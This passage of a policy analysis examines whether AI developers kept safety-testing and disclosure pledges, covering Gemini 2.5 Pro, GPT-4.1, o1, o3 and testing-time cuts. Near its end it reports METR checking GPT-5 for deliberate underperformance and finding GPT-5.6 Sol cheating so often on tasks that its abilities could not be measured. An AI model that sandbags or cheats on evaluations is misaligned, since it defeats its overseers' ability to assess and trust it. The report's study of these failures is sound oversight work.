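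But Google also told TIME that it had shared the model with UK AISI only after the public release on 25 March. TIME does not report how long after, or when the other three testers received it. The spokesperson's general statement could easily lead readers to think that the institute had checked the model before its release. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed in development until June, so a test in April or May was still part of the development process, as Google might point out. But hundreds of millions of people could use the model in the meantime.

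In its statement to Fortune, according to Nolan, Google stood by its testing and reporting processes and again cited UK AISI.

Before any of this was public, a parliamentary question on 2 July asked what assessment the technology secretary had made of Google's compliance with the Seoul commitments in relation to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025) reproduces the minister Feryal Clark's answer of 7 July. Clark wrote that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that UK AISI was talking with all major developers about their frameworks. She also welcomed Google's recently published framework and its plans to publish safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

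The question was about compliance, but the department's reply contained no assessment to help Parliament decide whether Google had kept its commitments. UK AISI is part of that department, so the department was well placed to know whether the institute had received the model before its release, though it may have had confidentiality obligations to Google. A magazine obtained the most important fact seven weeks after the reply.

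### Did the commitments cover the model?

The first two parts of the test for nonperformance have the same answers for all three paragraphs. The commitments had been in force since May 2024, and Google treated them as still applying in its August statement. Google advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as leading common benchmarks, so it can hardly claim the model fell short of the frontier.

The Seoul definition of frontier AI has no exemption for experimental models. Whether the March release counted as "deployment" matters only for paragraph I, because paragraphs VII and VIII do not use the word. Even if Google were right about what "experimental" means, it would still have to tell the public how it assessed the model and who took part.

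### Paragraph I: assessing the risks before deployment

PauseAI argues that Google broke the spirit of paragraph I because it published its first safety report almost a month after the release and did not mention external testing in it. Paragraph I does not require companies to publish anything, so a late report is at most indirect evidence that the tests were late too. On that basis, Bankston suggested in April that Google "hadn't finished its safety testing" when it released the model, but also acknowledged that Google might have finished the tests and held back the results.

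Google has consistently said that it tested the model before releasing it. Its spokesperson told Fortune this on 2 April, Doshi told TechCrunch the same the next day, and the first model card refers to evaluations and red-teaming "held prior to release". Dataconomy's *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (2025) also reports Google's general statement that it does adversarial red-teaming before releases. No employee or tester has publicly contradicted the company. Google therefore probably ran at least its ordinary safety tests before 25 March.

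It is less certain whether Google tested the model for severe risks. Its 2 April statement to Fortune mentions development evaluations and assurance evaluations. In its June report, Google says its baseline assurance evaluations cover matters such as content policies and unfair bias, and it discusses tests under the Frontier Safety Framework separately. The statement may therefore not have been about severe risks.

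In the April card, Google listed the framework tests among its evaluations from before the release. By 9 May it had dropped the words "prior to release" and moved the framework tests to their own section. There it wrote that tests of the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, "gave us confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach" the critical levels. It then gave the results for 2.5 but didn't state when it had run those tests.

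This may only be a change of wording in a card that now had to cover two versions of the model. But it could also mean that on 25 March Google was relying on tests of an older model for severe risks. Google designed its alert thresholds to allow this kind of inference. If a model stays below a threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the corresponding critical level. The inference held in this case, since Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed one alert threshold but reached no critical level.

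Even so, paragraph I requires an assessment of "that model or system". Inferring a new model's risks from another model's is a weak way to meet this requirement when Google itself says the new model shows "marked improvements across the board". If Google ran no severe-risk tests on 2.5 Pro itself before the release, I think most readers of paragraph I would call that a failure. Showing that it ran none would require the dates of the tests.

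Google's admission about UK AISI is better evidence on paragraph I than anything in PauseAI's note, because it shows that Google released the model before it could have considered the institute's results. But the admission does not establish a breach. According to AGORA's copy of the commitments, a company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for Google is the United States, even though DeepMind is in London. Companies also need to consider outside results only "as appropriate", which leaves the choice of testers largely to Google.

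The choice is still open to criticism. In the July edition of the technical report, Google says it sends outside groups its most capable models, with the largest jumps in capability, so it evidently considered such testing appropriate for 2.5 Pro. But the version those groups tested, Preview 05-06, apparently dates from May, too late for their findings to affect the decision of 25 March. Some groups may have seen an earlier version, since Google had already mentioned outside testers by 28 April, but there is no public evidence that any had access before the release.

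### Paragraph VII: telling the public

Google eventually published what paragraph VII seems to call for. The updated card describes its methods and gives results for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks, automated AI research and deceptive behaviour. The dispute is about whether Google published this too late, which is difficult to settle because the paragraph sets no date.

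The exception for details that are risky to publish or commercially sensitive cannot explain the delay, because Google published the severe-risk results after 34 days, when they were no less sensitive.

If Google had those results when it released the model on 25 March, it let people use the model for a month without telling them that it had passed a warning threshold for cyberattacks. If it did not have them, the late report is easier to excuse, but Google's position under paragraph I is worse. The least damaging explanation is that Google had the results and needed a few weeks to check and write them up, but it could have delayed the release until that was done.

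Google has two reasonable replies. Paragraph VII can be read as requiring only a general account of a company's methods, which Google had published in its Frontier Safety Framework and updated in February 2025. Strictly requiring reports on release day might also lead safety staff to rush their tests or spend the last days before a launch on paperwork. But a company that wanted more time to avoid this could have announced in advance that reports would follow within, say, a month. Google instead described its report as "forthcoming" and gave an explanation nine days after the release.

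On a literal reading, Google kept this promise. But the promise was meant to let outsiders see how a company manages the risks of its models, and judged by that purpose, Google kept it late. Google's own files document the dates, except for 28 April. The claim that the lateness broke the commitment remains a disputed allegation.

### Paragraph VIII: who took part

Paragraph VIII, on outsiders' role, lacks paragraph VII's exception for commercially sensitive information. The heading above both paragraphs uses the phrase "appropriately transparent", which gives a company some room over detail, but hardly enough to omit whether any government was involved.

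PauseAI's argument is that Google did not state this "even after being asked directly by reporters". Strictly, a company owes the explanation to the public and does not have to give it to any particular journalist, so failing to answer Fortune was not in itself a breach. It does make it harder to believe that Google merely overlooked the point. What matters more is what it published:

- The 16 April card does not mention outside testers.
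- The updated card mentions unnamed "third party external testers". The British institute appears in the 9 May version only in a footnote about its testing software.
- The technical report describes the outside groups as including civil society and commercial organisations. According to PauseAI, none of the reports up to June states whether governments took part.

Google's best defence is that paragraph VIII concerns "the process of assessing the risks of their AI models", with "models" in the plural. This could mean that a company owes only a general description of how it works with outsiders, not a separate explanation for each release. Google had already given such a description in its 2024 report on Gemini 1.5 and repeated it in June. Under either reading, paragraph VIII does not require a company to name its testers, so the complaint about their anonymity goes beyond the text.

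The defence does not cover the omission of governments. Paragraph VIII gives them as its first example of an outside actor, and Google had shared several generations of Gemini with UK AISI. A report that covers testing of Gemini 2.5 by charities and companies but leaves out a government institute doesn't explain how governments are involved. Google has not disclosed when UK AISI received the model, and if that was after mid-June, the report could not have mentioned it. But in that case the report should have said that no government had tested the model yet, because paragraph VIII requires that kind of answer too.

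Google supplied the main missing fact on 29 August, 157 days after the release, through a spokesperson and in response to a campaign. The answer, as TIME reported it, gave no date for UK AISI's access and did not address the US government, which Nolan and Kahn had also asked about. PauseAI's "explicitly violated" is a little too strong, because the clause has no deadline. Still, five months is a long time to withhold a one-sentence answer to a question reporters had already asked. The fairest conclusion is that Google did not carry out paragraph VIII for this model during those months and has since done so only in part.

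### Did other companies disclose less?

Other companies have also released models or tools with late or missing safety reports. TIME noted that xAI had not published one for Grok 4. OpenAI published its report on Deep Research 22 days after releasing the tool, the same delay as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Critics also faulted Meta for the short card it published for Llama 4 and OpenAI for not publishing a report on GPT-4.1. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group was also concerned about other companies but had chosen Google because DeepMind is in London.

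This is a fair objection to any suggestion that Google was the worst offender, since by the end of April Google had published detailed severe-risk results, which xAI did not do for Grok 4. But a rival's missing report does not affect whether Google kept its own Seoul commitments. Google was also being held to a common standard. Transformer noted at the time that when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were all generally publishing model cards with their new models.

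Google's practice improved in some respects, mostly before the letter appeared. The company updated the card within three days of releasing the 05-06 version, if that label gives the release date, as 03-25 did for the first version. But it had repeated only some of the cybersecurity tests and inferred the other severe-risk results from those of the March version. The June report has the same date as the latest version it covers. In a May blog post, *Gemini 2.5*, Google wrote that it was "taking extra time" with Deep Think for more frontier safety evaluations and further input from safety experts.

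Google's August statements only partly met the parliamentarians' third demand, by naming four testers and giving an approximate time for one of them. They did not define deployment or give a timeline for future reports.

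## When may a company say a model needs no safety report?

On 14 April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. It said that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so would not get one. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks earlier, also without a safety report, but had said that one was on the way. OpenAI's own benchmark scores mostly support its description of GPT-4.1, and no pledge it had signed clearly required a card. But "frontier" has no fixed meaning, and each company decides whether its own models count as frontier models.

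### OpenAI's reasons and the critics' reply

GPT-4.1 came with two smaller versions, mini and nano. At first only developers could use them, through OpenAI's API, which lets other companies build its models into their products. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* said the new models beat GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini "across the board" and called GPT-4.1 "a leading model for coding". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the release that week in *GPT-4.1 Is a Mini Upgrade* and could find no mention of safety in anything OpenAI had published about it.

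When a reporter asked about this for CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, a spokesperson pointed to the clause in the new version of the Preparedness Framework that sets which deployments the framework covers, and to the scope rule in OpenAI's copy of the July 2023 White House commitments.

The Preparedness Framework is a poor answer because that clause determines which models OpenAI must test, not what it must publish. The new version is also dated 15 April, the day after the release, although CyberScoop reports that the change came before the release. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, published in February 2025, described the older version as a way to verify that risks were acceptable "prior to any model release". The White House rule is more relevant because it limits the scope of a pledge to publish reports.

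Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, accepted that people could disagree about whether fine-tuned models (existing models given further training) need testing. He also thought removing a commitment was better than keeping it and not following it. But he wanted OpenAI to be "clearer about having backed off this previous commitment". Mowshowitz thought GPT-4.1 added very little risk beyond that of models already on the market, but he objected to the precedent. He would have settled for one sentence saying that OpenAI had run its usual tests and found nothing new.

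### Was GPT-4.1 a frontier model?

OpenAI's launch post compares GPT-4.1 with four of the company's earlier models. GPT-4o was the general-purpose model that many businesses used. GPT-4.5 was larger and much more expensive. The other two, o1 and o3-mini, are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. All scores are percentages.

| Test | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini |
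|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 54.6 | 33.2 | 38.0 | 41.0 | 49.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 66.3 | 46.0 | 69.5 | 75.7 | 77.2 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 48.1 | 13.1 | 36.7 | 74.3 | 87.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 90.2 | 85.7 | 90.8 | 91.8 | 86.9 |
| MultiChallenge (instructions in long conversations) | 38.3 | 27.8 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 39.9 |

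The post has 15 such comparisons for academic knowledge, coding and following instructions. GPT-4.1 beats GPT-4o on all of them. It beats o3-mini on five and o1 on three. It beats GPT-4.5 on four, ties it on one and loses to it on nine, with one score missing.

**The July 2023 definition** covers models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". GPT-4.1 was not more powerful overall than o1, which beat it on 12 of the 15 measures. GPT-4.1 did not lead the industry in coding either, since Google had reported a higher score on SWE-bench Verified, 63.8%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro in March. The definition therefore excludes GPT-4.1, unless the frontier stays fixed at the level of GPT-4, which GPT-4.1 easily exceeds. However, the definition's phrase "currently released models" fits a moving frontier better.

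The word "overall" also makes it easier to exempt specialised models. CNAS warned in 2023 that the rule would probably miss narrow systems without GPT-4's breadth. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* later described GPT-4.1 as "a specialized model that excels at coding tasks".

**The September 2023 definition** compares a new model with the most advanced one its own company has produced. It excludes GPT-4.1 more clearly than the July definition does. OpenAI presented GPT-4.1 as an improvement on GPT-4o, but OpenAI's most advanced model was o1 or, if unreleased models count, o3, an early version of which it was already using in another product in February. If reasoning models are left out, the comparison is with GPT-4.5, which beat GPT-4.1 on most of the tests. The September definition may never have bound OpenAI, since the company signed in the first round.

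The Seoul definition of a frontier model is open to dispute because a model only has to match the most advanced ones, and the definition doesn't say it must match them overall. GPT-4.1 set a record on a test of understanding long videos, according to OpenAI, and equalled o1 on a test of reasoning across long documents. It could take in a million tokens (word fragments) at once, about eight times as many as GPT-4o. If matching the best models in several respects is enough, GPT-4.1 was a frontier model. OpenAI could reasonably reply that a model 26 points behind o1 in mathematics does not match it, and the definition gives no way to settle the disagreement.

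Even if the Seoul commitments applied to GPT-4.1, they would have required a risk assessment before deployment and a public account of how the company carries out its commitments. Neither has to be a system card. OpenAI has said that GPT-4.1 "went through standard safety evaluations", but not when it did. On this evidence, OpenAI did not break any of these three commitments by not publishing a system card.

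In April 2025 OpenAI said it had not written a system card for GPT-4.1 because the model was not a frontier model. This was a departure from its earlier practice. In its February update, OpenAI listed the system cards it had released since signing the White House commitments. They included cards for an image generator, a video generator and an agent that uses a web browser, none of which was its most capable model overall. OpenAI also published a card in February for GPT-4.5, the model that GPT-4.1 replaced in the API. The first edition of *GPT-4.5 System Card* stated that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model either, a line OpenAI soon removed.

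### The results OpenAI published in May

On 14 May OpenAI opened GPT-4.1 to paying ChatGPT subscribers and GPT-4.1 mini to everyone, including free users who had used up their GPT-4o allowance. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's Michelle Pokrass said the company had planned to offer the model only in the API but changed its mind because users wanted it. OpenAI published safety results for GPT-4.1 the same day, 30 days after the API release, on a new website called the Safety Evaluations Hub.

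GPT-4.1 gave a safe response to 99% of standard harmful requests and 86% of harder ones. It scored 0.96 out of 1 against human-written jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards), but only 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic jailbreak test, which was lower than o3 and the much smaller GPT-4o mini. VentureBeat also reported scores for factual accuracy and for obeying a developer's instructions over a user's, but none for weapons, cyberattacks or bias, which a White House report should discuss. The hub therefore gave users part of a safety report, a month late.

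By then SplxAI, a company that sells safety testing, had run its own tests. It gave GPT-4.1 the same instructions, including 11 security rules, that it had used to turn GPT-4o into a financial-advice chatbot. Over more than 1,000 simulated cases, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off-topic and allow deliberate misuse. Part of this difference probably came from the instructions, which SplxAI had written for the older model. SplxAI got better results with new instructions based on OpenAI's advice, but writing them took four to five hours. Dominik Jurinčić, one of the testers, pointed out that OpenAI had advertised GPT-4.1 as a sort of successor to GPT-4o, so many businesses would switch. Some would presumably keep their old instructions, and a warning on release day would have helped them.

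In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published tests of each other's models. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o4-mini were more willing than the more advanced o3 to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. Capability is a sensible way to decide which models need tests for catastrophic risks, but a poor guide to which ones will help someone make drugs. A safety report would not have made GPT-4.1 safer, and GPT-4o, which had one, showed the same weakness. But with a report for each, customers could have compared the two models.

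### Late, brief and borrowed reports

OpenAI and other companies have released models with little or no safety information without saying that the models were too minor to need any.

OpenAI could hardly have argued that deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, needed no safety report. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) announced the tool on 2 February for subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month. The model behind it scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, compared with 13% for the best of OpenAI's earlier models. The comparison flatters deep research somewhat because it could browse the web during the test. On 7 February, OpenAI promised to publish a system card "before we expand access". OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) is dated 25 February. Willison's *Deep research System Card* (2025) notes that the company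 began opening the tool to $20-a-month subscribers that same day.

OpenAI therefore kept its February promise, if only by hours. The card also says that the company finished its safety testing and internal reviews before the Pro launch and then did more testing before the wider one. This is a better way to stage a release than Google's use of the "experimental" label for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because OpenAI said in advance what would happen before the next stage. But anyone willing to pay $200 could use the tool from the first day, and those customers waited 23 days for the card. (TIME counted 22.)

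Meta published a model card for Llama 4 when it released the model on 5 April 2025, but critics objected to how little the card contained. No fuller safety report is known to have followed. A brief card matters more for a model that anyone can download, because Meta cannot recall the copies if a problem emerges later.

xAI's Grok 4 is the hardest case to defend. The company released it on 9 July 2025 without a card, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. xAI could not say the model was behind the frontier, since it was advertising Grok 4 as the most intelligent in the world. Its best argument is that the framework was still a draft, written for models not yet in development. xAI did eventually publish a model card, dated 20 August, 42 days after the release. It may have gone online later than that, because TIME still described it as missing on 29 August.

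A company can also rely on the report for an earlier model. When OpenAI released o3-pro in June 2025, it told users that this was the same underlying model as o3, set to think for longer, and referred them to o3's system card. This is fair, provided the extra thinking time doesn't add much capability.

| Model | Release | First safety report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research | 2 February 2025 | System card, 25 February | 23 days |
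| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Short model card, 16 April | 22 days |
| Llama 4 | 5 April 2025 | Brief model card, 5 April | None |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No card; some test scores, 14 May | 30 days to the scores |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | o3's system card, from April | None |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Model card dated 20 August | At least 42 days |

### Releases in 2026

By 2026 all five of the companies that released these models or competed with them at the top of the market were publishing cards for at least some of their leading models. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that presents safety reports as trading cards, covers 28 models up to September 2026. These are its entries from 2026 for the five companies:

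| Company | Models with a card |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3 Codex (February), GPT-5.4 (March), GPT-5.5 (April), GPT-5.6 Sol (July), GPT-6 Astra (September) |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 (April), Opus 4.8 (May), Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 (June), Opus 5 (July), Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September) |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro (February), Gemini 3.8 Flash (September) |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Glimmer (August), Muse Spark 1.3 (September) |
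| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | Grok 4.6 (August) |

This is encouraging, especially for SpaceXAI, but it is weak evidence about whether cards were late. The site gives only one date per model, to the month, so a card published three weeks late would appear to be on time. The site also lists only models that have cards, and omits many of those, so it cannot show how many models were released without one.

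According to its own records, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 5 March. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), dated 4 May, covers an everyday chat model and includes tests of harmful requests, jailbreaks and health advice. So OpenAI is again writing safety reports for models that are not its most capable. The release note for GPT-5.4 mini, which reached free users on 18 March, does not mention a safety report, though OpenAI may have published one elsewhere.

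One complaint from July 2026 was that Google had published no report on Gemini 3.5 comparable to its report on Gemini 3. The Free Systems index has no card for Gemini 3.5, but that doesn't confirm the complaint, because the index has none for Gemini 3 either, and the complaint is premised on Gemini 3 having had a report. The allegation could be true, but confirming it would require comparing Google's own documents for the two models.

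### A limit on the exemption

There is a good case for exempting minor models from full reports. In March 2026 alone, OpenAI announced GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.4 mini and two updates to GPT-5.3 Instant, one of which mainly removed teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe". Free Systems puts the GPT-6 Astra card at 28,000 words. A report of that length on a change in phrasing would benefit nobody, and the staff who wrote it would have less time for the next model that might help someone build a weapon. Mowshowitz assumed that in April 2025 OpenAI's testers were busy with o3 and o4-mini, which came out two days after GPT-4.1. If so, they were right to put those models first.

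But small changes can also go wrong. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model too agreeable. In June it withdrew an update to o4-mini after less than a week, when its monitoring tools detected more harmful or suspicious content. That update was only meant to improve the length of the model's answers. A long report might not have prevented either mistake, but both are reasons to repeat a basic set of safety tests after every change and publish the scores.

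The exemption also automatically covers more models when the frontier advances, because the threshold for requiring a report rises with the best model on the market. If a rival launches a better model, a company may no longer have to report on one it is about to release.

A better rule would require a company to publish a short statement on the day it releases each new model. The statement would include the model's scores on the company's standard safety tests, the name of the last model that had a full report, and an explanation of why that report is still adequate. This would take little work. OpenAI published much of this information for GPT-4.1 in May, and in its note on o3-pro it named the earlier report and gave a reason for relying on it.

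A full report would be due when a model is clearly more capable than the last fully reported one on any test the company uses for severe risks, or when it can do something that report did not cover, such as browse the web. The comparison has to be with the last fully reported model because small gains can add up. Suppose a model with a full report scores 70 on a test of hacking skill, and the company treats a rise of more than five points as significant. It then releases models that score 74, 78 and 82. Each scores only four points higher than the one before, so a company that compared each model with the previous release would not have to write a full report on any of them. Under the proposed rule, the model that scores 78 needs one because it is eight points above the last model the public has a full report on.

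Under this rule, deep research would have needed its card on 2 February, before the first Pro subscriber used it. For GPT-4.1, a short statement on 14 April would probably have been enough, though new tests of its hacking skills might have been needed because of its coding scores. The company would still choose and run the tests, so the rule works only if the company runs them properly and on the model it releases.

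## Was the released model the one tested, and for how long?

OpenAI ran some of its most important safety tests for o1, released in December 2024, on an earlier version of the model, and did not make this clear in its safety report until two weeks after the release. In April 2025, people who had tested OpenAI's models said they now had days for work that had once taken months. None of OpenAI's pledges or policies set a minimum testing time or clearly required tests on the final version, so these practices lowered the standard of testing without clearly breaking a promise. OpenAI may have broken a different promise, to test versions of its models specially trained to be dangerous, because it reportedly did this only for older models.

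### From six months to days

The Financial Times published *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) on 11 April 2025. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its latest models, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had up to six months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that some of the newer testing periods were shorter than a week. OpenAI released its next major model, o3, five days after the Financial Times article.

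Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* repeats several of the testers' remarks. Someone who knew about the testing of o3 said, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important." Another person recalled that testers had found dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 only after two months of work. This is the article's best argument for long testing windows, because a tester with only a week would probably have missed those capabilities.

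The claim about short testing windows rests on unnamed sources, but there were eight of them, and staff and outside testers would not all have seen the same tests. OpenAI also defended the shorter windows without denying them. It said automation had made its testing more efficient and, according to Windows Central, had allowed it to cut the time. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

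GPT-4 is a generous baseline, since OpenAI had already tested one major model much faster. In 2024 the Washington Post, in a story reprinted by the Sun Journal, reported that OpenAI had fitted its Preparedness Framework tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date in May. Three people said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process." Before testing began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party.

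A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also unnamed, told the Post that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but admitted the timing had been "squeezed". The team had spent the previous weeks on dry runs and had human evaluators standing by in different cities. It had also agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests showed anything alarming, OpenAI would release an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

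The plan was sensible because it gave the company something to release if the new version failed. But it depended on the Safety Advisory Group recognising a problem in time, and the team had warned the group that it would have little time to study the results. OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners" and had committed to allowing more time in future.

### What METR says about its own access

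METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI models could cause catastrophic harm, has evaluated many of OpenAI's models before release and published details of its access. METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before the model's release in February 2025. Its work on o3 and the smaller o4-mini took 15 days. It had access to GPT-5 four weeks before the model's release in August 2025.

METR wrote that it had tested o3 "in a relatively short time" and with only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. It expected that more effort would produce higher scores. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported these remarks, but its first version could be read to mean that METR had less time for o3 than for o1, a comparison METR had not meant to make. TechCrunch corrected this on 27 April, according to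 All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, a reworded copy of the story.

| Model | Released | Testing time | Who was testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Up to six months | Testers described by the Financial Times |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | One week | OpenAI's preparedness team |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | One week | METR |
| o3 | April 2025 | 15 days | METR |
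| o3 | April 2025 | Reportedly less than a week | Some other testers |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Four weeks | METR |

In the table, the figures for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 run from METR's first access to the release, while the figure for o3 is how long the work took. Even so, METR's time seems to have grown during 2025. This does not contradict the Financial Times, because OpenAI may have given other groups less time than METR, or given testers an early checkpoint for two weeks and the final one for a few days.

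METR also got a better kind of access to GPT-5, which made its four weeks more useful than they would have been with only the model's final answers. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that greater access had allowed "a more meaningful evaluation than with past models". METR could have an AI system review the model's reasoning, which helped it conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions meant to show whether the test results were misleading.

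OpenAI did not give METR this kind of role with every later model. The list in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* includes no OpenAI models between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, though OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in that period. Other groups may have tested those models, and OpenAI had not promised to involve METR each time.

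The White House, citing security concerns, asked OpenAI to limit the June preview of GPT-5.6 to partners that the government approved, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. METR published its evaluation on 26 June, 13 days before the public release, so outsiders could read an independent assessment before most people could use the model. By contrast, METR's reports on o3 and GPT-5 came out on release day.

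The preview doesn't show that OpenAI had decided to allow more time for testing, since the government asked for it. The preview would also be a poor time to run tests that a policy requires before deployment, because the partners were already using the model.

### Why a late change can matter

A company can change a model after testers have finished with a checkpoint. It can train the model further, which may make it more skilled or more willing to answer harmful requests. It can rewrite the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, or adjust the filters that block dangerous answers. It can also give the model new tools, such as a web browser.

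OpenAI measured the effect of one such tool, web browsing, in its *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025). On a multiple-choice test of hard-to-find practical knowledge about making biological weapons, browsing raised the score of the o3 version prepared for launch by 7% but did not help o4-mini. On another test, in which models had to find mistakes in laboratory procedures, the only version of either model to beat the median expert with a PhD was a version of o3 that could browse the web and that OpenAI had trained not to refuse requests. Testing o3 only without browsing would have made it appear less dangerous.

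However, the released version is not always the best one to test. When OpenAI asked o3 about planning a biological attack, the launch version consistently refused. A "helpful-only" version, without the training that teaches a model to refuse, scored above 20% at every stage of creating a biological threat, including planning. Testing the launch version shows whether the refusals work, while testing the helpful-only version shows what someone could get out of the model by getting around them. A company needs both tests, and the results are most useful if both versions come from the same late stage of training.

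### The tests that were not about the released o1

When OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, it wrote in the original *o1 System Card* (2024) that the tests covered "the full family of o1 models" and that the exact scores of the version in use "may vary slightly". Readers soon noticed that o1 did worse on some tests than o1-preview, the version it replaced. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon explained that the company had run some of the tests on an earlier checkpoint, which was worse at following instructions, and said the released version "should be better".

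In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had published a safety report largely about a different model from the one it released. He asked the company on 11 December which results applied to the released version, and two days later he had not received a substantive answer.

In a section added to the *o1 System Card* (2024) on 19 December, OpenAI reported that external red-teaming and the Preparedness Framework evaluations had used a checkpoint called "o1-near-final-checkpoint", while the tests of harmful requests and jailbreaks had used the version released on 5 December. OpenAI said that between the two versions it had improved how well the model followed instructions and kept to a requested format, without changing the base model. It had "determined that prior frontier testing results are applicable".

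Mowshowitz was right that the Preparedness evaluations, which OpenAI used to decide whether it could release the model at all, were run on the earlier checkpoint. OpenAI has admitted this but does not accept that it made the results unreliable. Mowshowitz also assumed that the results on harmful requests came from that checkpoint, but OpenAI says they did not.

Better instruction-following can make a large difference to a model's results on tests of dangerous skills. In many of these tests, the model has to operate software over many steps, and a command in the wrong format can ruin an attempt. When METR tested o1, it estimated that about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly. A version that followed instructions better might have succeeded in some of those attempts.

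Roon also defended the results by saying that the Preparedness evaluations were meant to certify that models were not dangerous, not to measure their abilities fully. This would be a good defence if OpenAI had tested a stronger version than it released. But by Roon's own account the released o1 was better than the tested version, so evidence that the tested version was safe doesn't establish that the released one was.

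OpenAI had rated o1 Medium on persuasion and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Medium was the highest level of risk after safeguards at which the Preparedness Framework then in force allowed deployment. There is no evidence that the released o1 exceeded that level, and Mowshowitz wrote that he would be surprised if it did. But the obvious way to check would have been to repeat the evaluations on the release version.

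The updated card still did not cover every version in use. OpenAI had launched an improved o1 on 17 December, two days before adding the explanation, and stated in a footnote that the card did not apply to that model.

### Later reports on which version was tested

OpenAI did better with its next reasoning model, o3-mini, released on 31 January 2025. The *o3-mini System Card* (2025), published the same day, named the two checkpoints tested and listed which tests used each. Red-teaming and two persuasion tests with human participants used a near-final version, and all the other evaluations used the final one.

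OpenAI had put the near-final version in a public jailbreaking contest on 4 January, so it had existed for at least 27 days by then. Contestants got harmful answers in 3.6% of their attempts. They had plenty of time to attack the model, but this result applies to the released o3-mini only if the later training did not weaken its safeguards.

For o3, OpenAI tested checkpoints during training and then ran what it called "a final automated eval sweep" on the versions it was preparing to launch. It also gave outside assessors early checkpoints and final launch candidates, but METR's tests were on earlier checkpoints. A similar final sweep for o1 would have addressed much of the criticism of that model.

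METR had access to the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and to a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. The model cheated so often that METR (2026) still could not measure its abilities reliably. METR's main measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

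METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the Critical level for AI self-improvement, partly because of other test scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR wrote that the review had not altered its conclusions, but warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

| Model | Tested on an earlier version | Tested on the final version or a launch candidate |
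|---|---|---|
| o1 | Outside red-teaming; Preparedness evaluations | Harmful requests, jailbreaks and other standard safety tests |
| o3-mini | Outside red-teaming; two persuasion tests | All other evaluations |
| o3 | METR's evaluation; some Preparedness tests | Final automated Preparedness tests |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None reported by METR | METR's evaluation |

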